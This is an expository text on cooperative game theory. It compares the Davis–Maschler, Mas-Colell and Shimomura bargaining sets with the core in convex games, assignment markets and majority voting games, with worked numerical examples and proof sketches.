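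At one end of this segment is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1), where player 5 takes everything that players 4 and 5 earn. Player 4 can object to player 5 by joining players 1 and 2 and dividing the coalition's worth of 1 as (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so that all three gain. Player 5 has to reply without player 4 and still keep 1. Player 5's best option is to recruit two of the first three players, for instance players 1 and 3. That coalition earns only 1, but it would have to give 1 to player 5, 0.4 to player 1 and 1/3 to player 3. The objection is therefore justified, and this proposal is in the least core but not in the Davis–Maschler set.

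In Mas-Colell's version, players 1 and 3 can counter the same objection by forming a pair and taking 1/2 each. Player 1 then gets more than the 0.4 that the objection offers, and player 3 gets more than the original 1/3. Neither has a stake in how players 4 and 5 share their earnings. Player 5, who benefits from the proposal, does not take part in the counterobjection, because this definition lets third parties defend a disputed share.

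Players 1 and 2 could even reply by themselves, by dropping player 4 and taking 1/2 each. Together they earn 1 with or without player 4, so they have no reason to give player 4 anything. The Davis–Maschler definition does not allow this reply, because only player 5 may answer, and only with a coalition that includes player 5. This is a weakness, because it lets player 4 claim a share of a gain to which player 4 contributes nothing.

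Players 1 and 2 have an excess of 1/3, so player 4 can join them and make everyone in the coalition better off whenever a is below 1/3, and player 5 cannot reply. By the same reasoning, player 5 has a justified objection against player 4 whenever 1 − a is below 1/3. If both get at least 1/3, neither has any objection against the other. For every other pair of players, the largest excesses s(i, j) and s(j, i) are both 1/3, so each player can answer the other's objections by the argument used for the prekernel. The Davis–Maschler set therefore contains the middle third of the segment.

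### How much a third party's reply can excuse

The Mas-Colell set contains the whole segment and extends beyond both ends along the same line. At (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, −100, 101), for example, player 4 gives player 5 a hundred units and gets nothing in return. Player 4 can object by leaving and earning 0. Players 1 and 2 can then form a pair and take 1/2 each, which counts as a counterobjection under Mas-Colell's definition even though it gives player 4 no reason to stay.

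A larger objecting coalition does not help. Coalitions of player 4 and two of the first three players, such as {1, 2, 4}, have the largest excess and can gain 100 + 1/3. Player 4 must gain 100, or it could reply by leaving alone, so 1/3 remains for players 1 and 2 together. Each of them must gain 1/3 to be safe from an offer by player 3, so they are 1/3 short. The shortfall is the same however much player 4 pays, so the Mas-Colell set of this superadditive game is unbounded.

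The table shows the payoffs a that each solution allows player 4 when player 5 gets 1 − a. In the last column, players 1, 2 and 3 get 1/3 each. The table uses Maschler, Peleg and Shapley's original definition of the least core.

| Solution | Players 4 and 5 by themselves | With the majority game added |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0 to 1 | none |
| Least core | 1/2 | 0 to 1 |
| Davis–Maschler set | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
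| Mas-Colell set | 0 to 1 | any number |
| Shimomura version | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Adding an unrelated group narrows the range in the player form and removes all limits in Mas-Colell's. The latter effect is general. If two groups gain nothing by cooperating, and the first group's division is in its own Mas-Colell set but not in its core, then the combined proposal is in the Mas-Colell set however the second group divides its worth. For an objection to withstand every reply, its gains in the first group would have to exceed that group's largest excess, and its gains in the second group would have to at least equal the second group's largest excess. No coalition can make such an objection, because the total gains would exceed the largest excess of any coalition in the combined game.

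Restricting the set to imputations prevents player 4 from falling below 0, but it still allows player 5 to take everything. When player 4 objects alone, Zhou's restriction on which coalitions may reply rules out the reply by players 1 and 2, because their coalition does not include player 4. It allows the reply by players 1 and 3 to the objection of players 1, 2 and 4, because those coalitions share player 1 and each has members that the other lacks.

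## Games in which the bargaining sets equal the core

In the five-player game of the previous section, the Mas-Colell set includes outcomes in which player 4 pays player 5 any amount, because two of the other three players can always reply to an objection. In some classes of games, every outcome outside the core faces an objection that has no such reply, so a bargaining set contains only the core. The best-known class is convex games, in which a player adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one inside it. All three bargaining sets equal the core in these games. Einy and colleagues mention several applications, including the division of a bankrupt estate and a producer whose costs per customer fall as more customers join.

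### A proof for convex games

Take a proposal x outside the core of a convex game. The payoffs of S and T add up to those of S∪T and S∩T, so subtracting them from the worths preserves the convexity condition:

e(S∪T) + e(S∩T) ≥ e(S) + e(T).

The gains game at x is convex too. Let g(S) be the worth of S in this game, which is the largest excess of any coalition inside S, or 0 if none is positive. Suppose that g(S) is the excess of R and g(T) is the excess of Q, where R or Q may be the empty coalition. Since R∪Q lies inside S∪T and R∩Q lies inside S∩T,

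g(S) + g(T) = e(R) + e(Q) ≤ e(R∪Q) + e(R∩Q) ≤ g(S∪T) + g(S∩T).

Every convex game has a non-empty core. By Holzman's theorem, every imputation outside the core therefore faces a justified objection in Mas-Colell's sense, so the Mas-Colell set of a convex game equals its core.

This objection may give some members of the coalition no gain, which Shimomura's version forbids. A suitable choice of coalition and gains solves the problem:

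1. If two coalitions have the largest excess E, their union and intersection have excesses that add up to at least 2E. Neither can exceed E, so both equal E. It follows that one coalition S with excess E lies inside all the others.
2. Let the players arrive one at a time, and pay each newcomer the amount by which g rises. The result is called a marginal vector. No payment is negative, and together they add up to E.
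3. Every marginal vector of a convex game is in its core. Each member of a coalition T adds at least as much to everyone who has already arrived as to the members of T among them, so T receives at least g(T) in total.
4. A member i of S who arrives last receives E minus the worth of the coalition of all other players. This is positive, because every coalition with excess E contains i.
5. The average of the marginal vectors over all orders of arrival therefore gives every member of S a positive amount. It is also in the core of the gains game, so S receives at least E and nothing is left for the players outside S.

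With these gains, everyone in S is better off and no coalition can reply. The Shimomura version therefore equals the core. Convex games are superadditive, so the Davis–Maschler set lies between the core and the Shimomura version and equals both.

For example, suppose there are four players and each coalition earns 1 for every pair of its members, so two players earn 1, three earn 3 and all four earn 6. At the payoffs (0, 0, 1, 5), players 1 and 2 have an excess of 1, players 1, 2 and 3 have an excess of 2, and no other excess is positive. If the players arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the gains are (0, 1, 1, 0), so player 1 gains nothing. The average over all orders is (5/6, 5/6, 1/3, 0), so players 1, 2 and 3 can object by taking 5/6, 5/6 and 4/3. Players 1 and 2 have no reason to drop player 3, because they would earn only 1 as a pair.

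If player 4 receives the remaining 3, these payoffs form a division in the core. Einy and colleagues prove that in a convex game there is always a justified objection in Mas-Colell's sense that pays the objecting coalition what it would get at a point in the core. They also show why players outside the objecting coalition cannot help with a reply. If a coalition S has the largest excess, the convexity condition gives e(T) ≤ e(S∩T) for every coalition T. A replying coalition could therefore drop its members outside S without reducing its excess. In the majority game, by contrast, player 3 can break up the pair of players 1 and 2 because player 2 can gain more with player 3 than alone.

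The argument works only if some coalition has the largest excess, and an infinite game may have no such coalition. Einy and colleagues consider a game with infinitely many players, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where a coalition earns 1 if only finitely many players are missing from it and 0 otherwise. This game is convex. Suppose the proposal gives the players 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Everyone except player 1 could leave and share 1 instead of 1/2, so the proposal is not in the core. But any objecting coalition can drop one of its members, still earn 1, and share what that member would have received. Every objection therefore has a reply, and the proposal is in the Mas-Colell set. The theorem still holds for infinite convex games in which worths change continuously as coalitions grow or shrink, as long as the combined payoff of a sequence of separate groups is the sum of the groups' payoffs.

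### Who proved the theorem

Michael Maschler, Bezalel Peleg and Lloyd Shapley proved the result for the player form in the early 1970s. Later papers disagree about who proved it for the Mas-Colell set. Einy and colleagues credit Proposition 3.3 of *A Consistent Bargaining Set* (1989), by Bhaskar Dutta, Debraj Ray, Kunal Sengupta and Rajiv Vohra. Izquierdo and Rafels also credit the 1989 paper. In the 1996 working paper that preceded their article, Einy and colleagues credit it with the result for the consistent bargaining set as well, in which a reply counts only if it survives further replies. But in *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games*, published in February 2026, Michel Grabisch and Silvia Lorenzini write that they know of no proof for the Mas-Colell set, and they attribute only the consistent case to Dutta and colleagues.

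The distinction matters because the consistent set is contained in the Mas-Colell set. If the Mas-Colell set equals the core, so does the consistent set, but the reverse does not follow. The reference to a numbered proposition supports the older attribution. Whatever the 1989 proposition covers, the theorem had a published proof by 1997, because the proof by Einy and colleagues includes finite games.

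Grabisch and Lorenzini prove equality with the core for a smaller bargaining set, which does not allow replies from inside the objecting coalition. Their proof needs this restriction because the objection comes from the largest coalition with the largest excess. If the smallest such coalition objects instead, using the averaged gains above, replies from inside it fail even without the restriction. The same argument works for their games with uncertain outcomes, because their theorem assumes that all players use the same probabilities and compare expected payoffs, so the expected worths form an ordinary convex TU game.

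### Convex games without transferable payoffs

Peleg and Sudhölter extend the result to NTU games. They call a game ordinal convex if any payoffs attainable for both S and T are also attainable for S∪T or S∩T. If such a game is also non-levelled, meaning that a member who gains can always pass some of the gain to the others, both the Davis–Maschler set and the Mas-Colell set equal the core. The same holds under a second form of convexity, which concerns what a group can add by merging with a larger coalition.

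A three-player example shows why the game has to be non-levelled. A player alone can get at most −1, while any larger coalition can give each member up to 0. The proposal (0, −1, −1) is outside the core because players 2 and 3 can leave and get 0 each. If player 2 makes this objection against player 1, player 1 can reply by joining player 3, with each getting 0. Neither of them loses by this reply, so the proposal belongs to the Davis–Maschler set. The reply fails under Mas-Colell's definition because neither of them gains.

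Marginal vectors are less informative in NTU games than in TU games. A TU game is convex exactly when all its marginal vectors are in the core, but Peleg and Sudhölter describe an NTU game, due to Nehemiah Asscher, whose marginal vectors are all in the core and whose bargaining sets are still larger than the core. A single player gets 0, and all three players together can divide 300 in any way. A pair can attain payoffs a and b if a + b is at most 210 and neither a + 3b nor 3a + b exceeds 450. The core consists of the marginal vectors, which are (0, 150, 150), (150, 0, 150) and (150, 150, 0). At (100, 100, 100), any pair can gain 10 in total. As in the majority game, the player left out can always outbid one partner, so both bargaining sets contain this proposal.

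### When equality implies convexity

In *A characterization of convex TU games* (2012), Josep Izquierdo and Carles Rafels prove that a zero-monotonic game is convex exactly when its core equals the Shimomura version of its bargaining set. A game is zero-monotonic if a player who joins a coalition always adds at least what they could earn alone.

A zero-monotonic game need not be convex for its Davis–Maschler and Mas-Colell bargaining sets to equal the core. The glove game is zero-monotonic but not convex, and both sets equal its core. Its Shimomura bargaining set is larger than the core because it contains a line segment.

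With three players, the converse has a short proof. Let single players earn 0, which only shifts the scale on which payoffs are measured. If a zero-monotonic game is not convex, then some player, say player 1, belongs to two pairs with v(12) + v(13) > v(123). Let t be half the difference, and consider the proposal

(0, v(12) − t, v(13) − t).

The payoffs add up to v(123), and zero-monotonicity ensures that none is negative. The pairs 12 and 13 each have an excess of t. The pair 23 has no positive excess, because players 2 and 3 already receive all of v(123). The two pairs with the largest excess share only player 1, who earns nothing alone. By the test based on ties, the proposal is therefore in the Shimomura version but outside the core. In the glove game, t is 1/2 and the proposal is (0, 1/2, 1/2), the far end of the segment.

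The theorem does not hold without zero-monotonicity. Suppose that players 1 and 2 lose 5 as a pair, all three players together earn 1, and every other coalition earns 0. Every imputation is then in the core, so the Shimomura bargaining set cannot be larger than the core. But the game is not convex, because players 1 and 2 earn less together than apart.

*The core and the steady bargaining set for convex games* (Izquierdo Aznar and Rafels, 2018) strengthens the converse for superadditive games by using Shimomura's steady bargaining set, a subset of the Shimomura version. An imputation belongs to the steady set if every coalition with a positive excess has a rival whose excess is at least as large and which satisfies Zhou's restriction on replies, meaning that the two coalitions overlap but neither contains the other. Even this smaller set equals the core only if the game is convex, so adding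 Zhou's restriction to the Shimomura version does not remove the extra solutions in games that are not convex. The three-player proposal above belongs to the steady set because the two pairs are rivals of this kind.

### Three and four players

In three-player games, the Mas-Colell set equals the core if the game is superadditive and has a non-empty core. These conditions are much weaker than convexity. *On the Coincidence of the Mas-Colell Bargaining Set and the Core* concerns this three-player case.

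In a three-player game with a nonempty core, the worths of the three pairs add up to at most 2v(N), because each player belongs to two pairs. The pairs' excesses at any imputation therefore add up to at most 0, so at most two pairs can have a positive excess. Any two pairs have a player in common. As in the glove game, that player can take the whole gain of the pair with the larger excess, so there is a justified objection to every imputation outside the core.

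Atay and Solymosi remark that the result holds in every three-player game with a nonempty core. But they define the Mas-Colell set over all preimputations, and under that definition the result requires superadditivity. In the game where players 1 and 2 lose 5 as a pair, player 1 can object to (−1, −1, 3) by leaving and getting 0, but player 2 can reply by doing the same. They cannot object together because their pair loses 5, so (−1, −1, 3) is in the Mas-Colell set even though both players would do better alone. In a superadditive game, they could raise a joint objection that gives each of them at least what they earn alone.

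With four players, superadditivity is no longer enough. Suppose every coalition containing at least two of players 1, 2 and 3 earns 1, except that all four players together earn 3/2. All other coalitions earn 0. In the core, each pair of the first three players must get at least 1, so the three get at least 3/2 in total. The only core division is therefore (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0).

Yet the Mas-Colell set contains (0, 0, 0, 3/2), which gives player 4 everything. The largest excess is 1, and each pair of the first three players can reach it. A justified objection would have to give every such pair a gain of at least 1. That requires a total gain of at least 3/2, but no coalition can gain more than 1. The first three players compete as in the majority game, so some pair can counter any objection.

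In the player form, if player 1 objects to player 4 by joining player 2, player 4 has to reply without player 1 and still keep 3/2. Player 4 cannot do this, because no coalition without player 1 earns more than 1. Tamás Solymosi proved in 2002 that the Davis–Maschler set equals the core in every game with up to four players and a non-empty core. The result does not extend to five players, because in 1976 Maschler found a five-player market whose Davis–Maschler set is larger than the core.

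### Markets in which traders form pairs or chains

Assignment games, which Shapley and Shubik introduced in 1972, have bargaining sets equal to the core however many traders there are. In these games, each buyer can trade with at most one seller, and each seller with at most one buyer. Each buyer-seller pair has a gain from trade, and a coalition earns the largest total gain it can get by matching its own buyers and sellers. The glove game with one buyer and two sellers is an example.

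The gains game also explains the equality here. At an imputation, the leftover gain of a buyer and a seller is the gain they could make together minus their payoffs, or 0 if that is negative. A coalition's worth in the gains game is the largest total leftover gain it can get by matching its buyers with its sellers, because anyone without a profitable match can be left out. The gains game is therefore another assignment game. Shapley and Shubik proved that every assignment game has a non-empty core, so every imputation outside the original game's core faces a justified objection.

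Solymosi used this argument in 1999 to prove that the Davis–Maschler set of an assignment game equals its core. In 2008 he extended the argument to all preimputations and so proved the same result for the Mas-Colell set.

If a trade requires three parties, the core may be empty. Atay and Solymosi study an exception, the supplier-firm-buyer game, in which every supplier must sell through a firm. The worth of a supplier, a firm and a buyer is the sum of the values of the supplier-firm link and the firm-buyer link, or 0 if that sum is negative. No two of them can earn anything without the third. Harborne Stuart proved in 1997 that these games always have a non-empty core.

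In a market with two suppliers whose costs are 3 and 4, one firm, and a buyer who would pay 10, the cheaper supplier's chain earns 7 and the other's earns 6. A proposal that gives 2 to the cheaper supplier, 0 to the other, 3 to the firm and 2 to the buyer leaves the second chain with an excess of 6 − 5 = 1. The gains game can be described as a market of the same kind by subtracting each supplier's payoff from the first link in its chain and the buyer's payoff from the second. The firm's payoff is also subtracted, and it can be split between the two links in any way because only their sum affects what a chain earns. In the resulting market, the first chain earns 0 and the second earns 1.

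At any imputation, the gains game is thus another supplier-firm-buyer game and has a non-empty core. Atay and Solymosi use a similar argument for preimputations with negative payoffs and conclude that both the Davis–Maschler set and the Mas-Colell set equal the core. They note that the argument also works for longer supply chains.

### The max-payoff test

The Shimomura version often contains more than the core in these markets. Izquierdo and Rafels (2010) give a quick way to detect this in any game with a non-empty core. Put the players in some order and assign payoffs as follows:

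- The first player gets what that player earns alone.
- Each later player except the last may stay alone or recruit any of the earlier players at the payoffs already assigned to them, and gets the most that this can yield.
- The last player gets whatever remains of v(N).

The result is the max-payoff vector for that order. If the Shimomura version equals the core, then the max-payoff vector for every order is in the core. So if even one of these vectors is outside the core, the Shimomura version is larger than the core.

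In one example, four players earn nothing alone, and any larger coalition earns 1 per member. The core is the single point (1, 1, 1, 1). In the order 2, 3, 1, 4, player 2 gets 0, and player 3 gets 2 by recruiting player 2. Player 1 also gets 2 by recruiting player 2, which is better than recruiting player 3 or both. Nothing remains for player 4, so the vector is (2, 0, 2, 0). This vector is outside the core because players 2 and 4 could earn 2 together. The Shimomura version adds proposals such as (4/3, 0, 4/3, 4/3). Here, each pair containing player 2 has an excess of 2/3, and the three pairs share only player 2, so the test based on ties applies.

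The proof uses the core division that gives each player in turn, in the chosen order, as little as possible. If the max-payoff vector is outside the core, some player gets more in this division than that player could earn with the earlier players. Izquierdo and Rafels lower this player's payoff slightly and divide the difference among the later players so that their claims balance. The new division is outside the core, but for every coalition that can gain by leaving, a rival coalition without one of its members can gain at least as much. The new division therefore belongs to the steady bargaining set, and so to the Shimomura version.

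They apply the test to a market with three buyers and three sellers, whose gains from trade are:

| | Seller 4 | Seller 5 | Seller 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Buyer 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Buyer 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The best matching pairs buyer 1 with seller 4, buyer 2 with seller 5 and buyer 3 with seller 6, for a total of 12. In the core, each of these pairs divides its own gain, so seller 6 gets at most 3. Buyer 1 and seller 6 could earn 4 together, so buyer 1 must get at least 1. But in any order that starts with buyer 1, the max-payoff vector gives buyer 1 nothing. That vector is therefore outside the core, and the Shimomura version is larger than the core.

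One of the added proposals is (0, 3, 0, 2.5, 3, 3.5), listing payoffs from buyer 1 to seller 6. Buyer 1 gets nothing but could gain 0.5 with either seller 4 or seller 6, like the owner of the left glove in the glove game. No player other than buyer 1 belongs to every coalition with an excess of 0.5, so the proposal is in the set by the test based on ties.

More generally, in a market with equally many buyers and sellers, the Shimomura version is larger than the core if someone in the best matching could make a larger gain with a different partner. Buyer 1 meets this condition here, since the match with seller 4 yields 3 and a match with seller 6 would yield 4.

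A game can pass the test even when the Shimomura version of its bargaining set is larger than the core. In the market with two owners of left gloves and two owners of right gloves, every max-payoff vector gives 1 to each player on one side and 0 to each player on the other. All these vectors are in the core, so the market passes the test, but its Shimomura bargaining set also contains vectors outside the core, as an earlier section showed.

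The 2012 theorem applies to assignment games because they are superadditive and therefore zero-monotonic. If a buyer could trade profitably with either of two sellers, the gains of the two possible pairs would add up to more than the three players could earn together, since the buyer can trade only once, and the game would not be convex. If nobody has more than one profitable partner, each coalition earns the sum of the gains of the pairs inside it, and the game is convex. The Shimomura version of the bargaining set therefore equals the core of an assignment game only in markets without competition for trading partners.

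## Voting and other games without transferable payoffs

The proofs that bargaining sets are non-empty have so far relied on players being able to pass payoffs to each other. A coalition's excess is a single number because its members can split their gain however they like, so a coalition with a larger excess can outbid a rival for a member they share. Without transfers, a coalition can reach only certain combinations of gains. Suppose that three voters choose between a, b and c, and that each gets 2 from their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their last:

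| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | a | c | b |
| Second choice | b | a | c |
| Last choice | c | b | a |

If voters 2 and 3 agree on c, they get 2 and 1 respectively. If voters 1 and 2 agree on a, they also get 2 and 1 respectively. With transferable payoffs, voter 1 could pay voter 2 enough to raise voter 2's payoff from a above the 2 from c. In this game payoffs can't be transferred, so voter 2 gets only 1 from a.

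The voters' payoffs also have no common scale. If voter 1's payoffs were 200, 100 and 0, the same coalitions would object and reply, but every sum that includes voter 1 would change. The prekernel and the least core compare such sums, so we can't use either to show that a bargaining set is non-empty here.

Both definitions carry over to NTU games if V(S), the set of payoff vectors that coalition S can attain, replaces the divisions of v(S). The members of S may take less than they can attain. In the Davis–Maschler version, everyone who joins player i's objection to player j must still gain, while j's reply must exclude i and leave none of its members worse off. In Mas-Colell's version, any coalition may still object or reply, provided that nobody loses and somebody gains. Each bargaining set contains the imputations that face no justified objection. An imputation is now a vector in V(N) that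 gives each player at least what they can get alone and is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no vector in V(N) makes everybody better off.

### The three-voter cycle

In *Bargaining Sets of Majority Voting Games*, Holzman, Peleg and Sudhölter (2007) model majority voting as a game without transferable payoffs. If more than half of the voters name the same alternative, it wins. Otherwise there is a deadlock and every voter gets 0, the same payoff as from their last choice. A majority can therefore guarantee its members their payoffs from any one alternative, while a smaller coalition can guarantee only 0. Voters may also give up part of their payoff from the winning alternative, which Holzman and colleagues compare to contributing to a candidate's campaign.

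An alternative is a weak Condorcet winner if no majority of voters prefers another alternative to it. The core of the voting game is non-empty exactly when such a winner exists. In the table above, two voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c and two prefer c to a, so the core is empty.

The Davis–Maschler set contains only (0, 0, 0). Any proposal based on electing a gives voter 3 nothing. If voter 1 gets a positive payoff, voter 3 can object to voter 1 by electing c with voter 2. Voter 1 needs voter 2 to reply, but c is voter 2's first choice and voter 1's last. If only voter 2 gets a positive payoff, voter 1 can object in the same way by electing b with voter 3. Proposals based on b or c fail for the same reasons. At (0, 0, 0), the target of any objection can reply by staying alone at 0. Because each alternative is somebody's last choice, (0, 0, 0) is weakly Pareto optimal.

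The Mas-Colell set contains every proposal in which all payoffs are between 0 and 1 and at least one of them is 0. At (1, 1, 0), for instance, the voters elect a and voter 1 throws away half of the payoff of 2 that a provides. Voters 2 and 3 can object by electing c, but voters 1 and 3 can reply by electing b, which raises voter 3 from 1 to 2 and leaves voter 1 at 1. If voter 1 kept the full payoff, the proposal would be (2, 1, 0), and the objection would be justified because voter 1 would lose by joining this reply. None of the three alternatives is therefore stable at its full value, and in every proposal in the set some voter throws away part of their payoff.

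### A fourth alternative

If we add an alternative d that all three voters rank third of four, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from first choice to last, electing d gives everybody 1, so (0, 0, 0) is no longer weakly Pareto optimal. But the objections that ruled out the other proposals still work. At (1, 1, 1), voter 3 can object to voter 1 by electing c with voter 2, who gets their first choice and cannot do better elsewhere. Holzman and colleagues show that every other imputation also faces a justified objection, so the Davis–Maschler set is empty.

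The Mas-Colell set contains (1, 1, 1), even though d loses to each of the other alternatives by two votes to one. If voters 1 and 2 object by electing a, voters 2 and 3 can reply by electing c, which gives voter 2 more than a does and voter 3 more than d does.

This kind of reply works in any majority voting game without a weak Condorcet winner, as long as the proposal is weakly Pareto optimal and gives nobody more than their second-worst alternative would. An objecting coalition has to elect some alternative, and a majority prefers another one, which it can elect in reply. Members of this majority who took part in the objection get more than the objection gave them. The others get an alternative they prefer to at least one other, so they get at least as much as in the proposal.

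With three or four alternatives, a proposal of this kind always exists unless there is a weak Condorcet winner, in which case electing that winner at full value is in the Mas-Colell set. Holzman and colleagues show that the set is also non-empty with five alternatives, using a longer case-by-case proof.

### Vohra's theorem and a game with an empty set

In *An existence theorem for a bargaining set* (1991), Rajiv Vohra proved that the Mas-Colell set of an NTU game is non-empty under a condition called weak balancedness. This is related to the condition Herbert Scarf used in 1967 to prove that a core is non-empty. Scarf's condition applies to families of coalitions among which the players can divide all their time, as in the test of Bondareva and Shapley. If every coalition in such a family can give its members their payoffs in a payoff vector x, then the grand coalition must be able to attain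 x.

Weak balancedness is sufficient for the bargaining set to be non-empty, but Chang and Lee's (1993) example in *A non-weakly balanced game with non-empty bargaining set* shows that it is not necessary. Nor is it sufficient for the variant in *Subbalanced games and bargaining sets* (Chang and Chen, 2006), where a replying coalition must share a member with the objecting one. That set can be empty in a weakly balanced game that is not superadditive.

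Vohra's theorem left open whether superadditivity could replace weak balancedness, at least in non-levelled games, where a member who gains can always pass some of the gain to the others. Peleg and Sudhölter answered this in 2005 with a voting game for four players and ten alternatives. Majority voting games are always superadditive, because two separate coalitions cannot both be majorities. Holzman and colleagues later found that six of the ten alternatives are enough to make the Mas-Colell set empty:

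| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | a | d | c | b |
| 2nd | b | a | d | c |
| 3rd | e | e | e | f |
| 4th | f | f | f | d |
| 5th | c | b | a | e |
| 6th | d | c | b | a |

A majority now requires three votes. Each alternative loses to exactly one other: b to a, c to b, d to c, a to d, e to d, and f to e. Alternatives a, b, c, and d form a cycle, as in the three-voter paradox.

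Suppose the proposal is to elect a.

1. Voters 2, 3 and 4 can object by electing d. This is voter 2's first choice, so a reply has to come from voters 1, 3 and 4, and the only alternative they can use is c. Voter 1 prefers a to c, so the objection is justified.
2. Voter 1 could make the reply possible by giving up enough to be no better off than under c. But then voters 1, 3 and 4 can use c as an objection of their own. The only possible reply is for voters 1, 2 and 4 to elect b, which voter 2 likes less than a.
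3. If voter 2 also gives up enough to be no better off than under b, both objections have replies. But now f would make all four voters better off, so the proposal is not weakly Pareto optimal.

Proposals based on the other five alternatives fail in the same way, after a chain of two to four objections. If every objection in the chain had a reply, each voter would get less than f gives them.

There is no justified objection to the proposal that gives everybody 0, and only the requirement of weak Pareto optimality excludes it. Shimomura drops this requirement when he allows the players to split into several coalitions. He proves that every NTU game then has at least one coalition structure with a division in his variant of the Mas-Colell set, though the division may be inefficient.

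The 2005 game has four more alternatives, each ranked close to one of a, b, c and d. These allow Peleg and Sudhölter to choose objections that make every member of the coalition strictly better off and that nobody can answer, even with a reply that only avoids losses. A slight change in the attainable payoffs does not create a reply to such an objection, so they could turn the game into a non-levelled one whose Mas-Colell set is still empty. By Vohra's theorem, that game cannot be weakly balanced. The Davis–Maschler set of the ten-alternative game is also empty, because every objection to a proposal in that set must have a reply, and these objections have none.

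### How often the sets are empty

| | Davis–Maschler set | Mas-Colell set |
|---|---|---|
| Never empty | up to 3 alternatives, with any number of voters | up to 5 alternatives, with any number of voters |
| Can be empty | from 4 alternatives, even with 3 voters | from 6 alternatives, with any even number of voters from 4 up |

The Davis–Maschler set can also be empty with four alternatives and 9, 15, 21 or more voters, in steps of six. Examples of an empty Mas-Colell set are much harder to find when the number of voters is odd, because two alternatives cannot tie. Holzman and colleagues report that their attempts to build small examples seemed to fail. They prove that examples exist, but their construction starts from at least 453 alternatives and needs more than 453! voters, a number with over 1,000 digits. The set is never empty with five alternatives, and they leave open how many more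 are needed for it to be empty with an odd number of voters.

Holzman and colleagues also estimate how likely the two sets are to be empty when voters are drawn at random from a population in which every possible ranking occurs. With the number of alternatives fixed, the probability that both sets are non-empty approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. This does not hold for the core. If all rankings are equally likely and there are at least three alternatives, the probability of a weak Condorcet winner approaches a limit below 1, and that limit falls towards 0 as the number of alternatives grows.

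The result holds because, in a large random electorate, every alternative is almost certain to be somebody's last choice, which makes the proposal that gives everybody 0 weakly Pareto optimal. That proposal then belongs to the Davis–Maschler set, and also to the Mas-Colell set if there is no weak Condorcet winner. The theorem may therefore guarantee only a deadlock in which everybody gets 0.

If each of n voters is replaced by k voters with the same ranking, the Mas-Colell set is non-empty once k is at least n + 2 for odd n, or n/2 + 2 for even n. Four copies of each voter are therefore enough in the four-voter game above. But the Davis–Maschler set of the ten-alternative game stays empty however many copies there are.

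The voting rule matters too. *Bargaining Sets of Voting Games* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 2004) studies plurality voting, where the alternative with the most votes wins, and approval voting, where each voter can support several alternatives. Under both rules, a lottery breaks ties. In the three-voter cycle, all three voters can then agree to a lottery that gives each alternative the same chance. If a first choice is worth 3, a second choice 2 and a third choice 0, the lottery is worth 5/3 to each voter, so (0, 0, 0) is no longer weakly Pareto optimal and the Davis–Maschler set is empty. The Mas-Colell set is non-empty in this cycle whatever the payoffs are. If every voter values a first choice more than twice as much as a second choice, no coalition can object to the lottery, so it belongs to both sets.

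### How selective the answer is

Holzman and colleagues suggest that the Mas-Colell set could be useful for choosing among up to five alternatives. Groups often decide by majority through a series of votes between pairs, but the result can depend on the order of the votes. The Mas-Colell set treats all alternatives alike and, when there are no more than five, always contains at least one compromise.

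With three alternatives and a weak Condorcet winner, the Mas-Colell set contains only the proposals that elect a weak Condorcet winner at its full value. The Davis–Maschler set can be larger. Suppose that two voters rank the alternatives a, b, c and two rank them c, b, a, with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices. At (1, 1, 0, 0), the first two voters get only half of what a is worth to them. No three voters can all gain by leaving, so this proposal is in the core and in the Davis–Maschler set. It is outside the Mas-Colell set because the grand coalition can object by electing a at full value, which makes two voters better off and harms nobody. Holzman's theorem that the Mas-Colell set contains the Davis–Maschler set does not apply here, because it requires a non-levelled game and this game does not meet that condition.

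Without a weak Condorcet winner, the Mas-Colell set becomes much less selective. Suppose three voters hold each of the rankings in the original cycle, so that six of the nine prefer a to b, six prefer b to c and six prefer c to a. The Mas-Colell set includes a proposal that elects a and gives one voter their full first-choice payoff and the other eight nothing. The six voters who prefer c to a can object by electing c. The favoured voter is one of the six who prefer b to c, but the other five are a majority on their own and can reply by electing b.

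The Davis–Maschler set excludes this proposal. When there is no weak Condorcet winner, no proposal in the set gives any voter the full value of their first choice, however many alternatives there are. If a voter received that value, any member of a majority that prefers another alternative could object to that voter. To reply without losing anything, the voter would have to elect their first choice again, which would leave every recruit from the objecting coalition worse off than under the objection.

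But the Davis–Maschler set is not selective in this game either. With three voters, it contained only (0, 0, 0), because the target of an objection had too few possible partners. With nine voters, another voter with the same ranking can take the objector's place in a reply. By a theorem of Peleg and Sudhölter, the set now contains every proposal that one of the alternatives can support and that gives no voter more than their payoff from their second choice. These proposals include electing any of the three alternatives, as long as the voters who rank it first give up the difference in payoff between their first and second choices.

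## Markets with many traders

Mas-Colell designed his bargaining set for markets, where a natural test of any solution is whether it selects the outcomes of trade at market prices. His set passes this test exactly when there are infinitely many traders. In large finite markets it can fail badly, while the older definition, in which a single player leads each objection, passes.

### Prices and the core

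In an exchange economy, each trader owns some goods, called an endowment, and has preferences over bundles of goods. An allocation divides the total among the traders. It is competitive, or Walrasian, if there are prices at which every trader gets the best bundle they can afford by selling their endowment. A coalition objects to an allocation by redistributing its own members' endowments. No coalition can object to a competitive allocation, so every competitive allocation is in the core. In 1963 Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf copied every trader in a finite economy n times and proved that the core shrinks to the competitive allocations as n grows. In 1964 Aumann proved that the core equals the set of competitive allocations when the traders form a continuum, like the points on a line, so that each owns a negligible share of the total.

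Anderson, Trockel and Zhou (1994), in *Nonconvergence of the Mas-Colell and Zhou Bargaining Sets*, study a market with two goods, say bread and wine. Half of the traders are bread owners, with 3 units of bread and 1 of wine, and the other half are wine owners, with 1 unit of bread and 3 of wine. A trader's utility is the square root of the product of their bread and wine holdings, so a trader who stays alone gets √3, about 1.732. A coalition with B units of bread and W units of wine can give its members any utilities that add up to √(BW), so this market is a TU game. In the only competitive allocation, the two goods have the same price and every trader ends up with 2 units of each, for a utility of 2.

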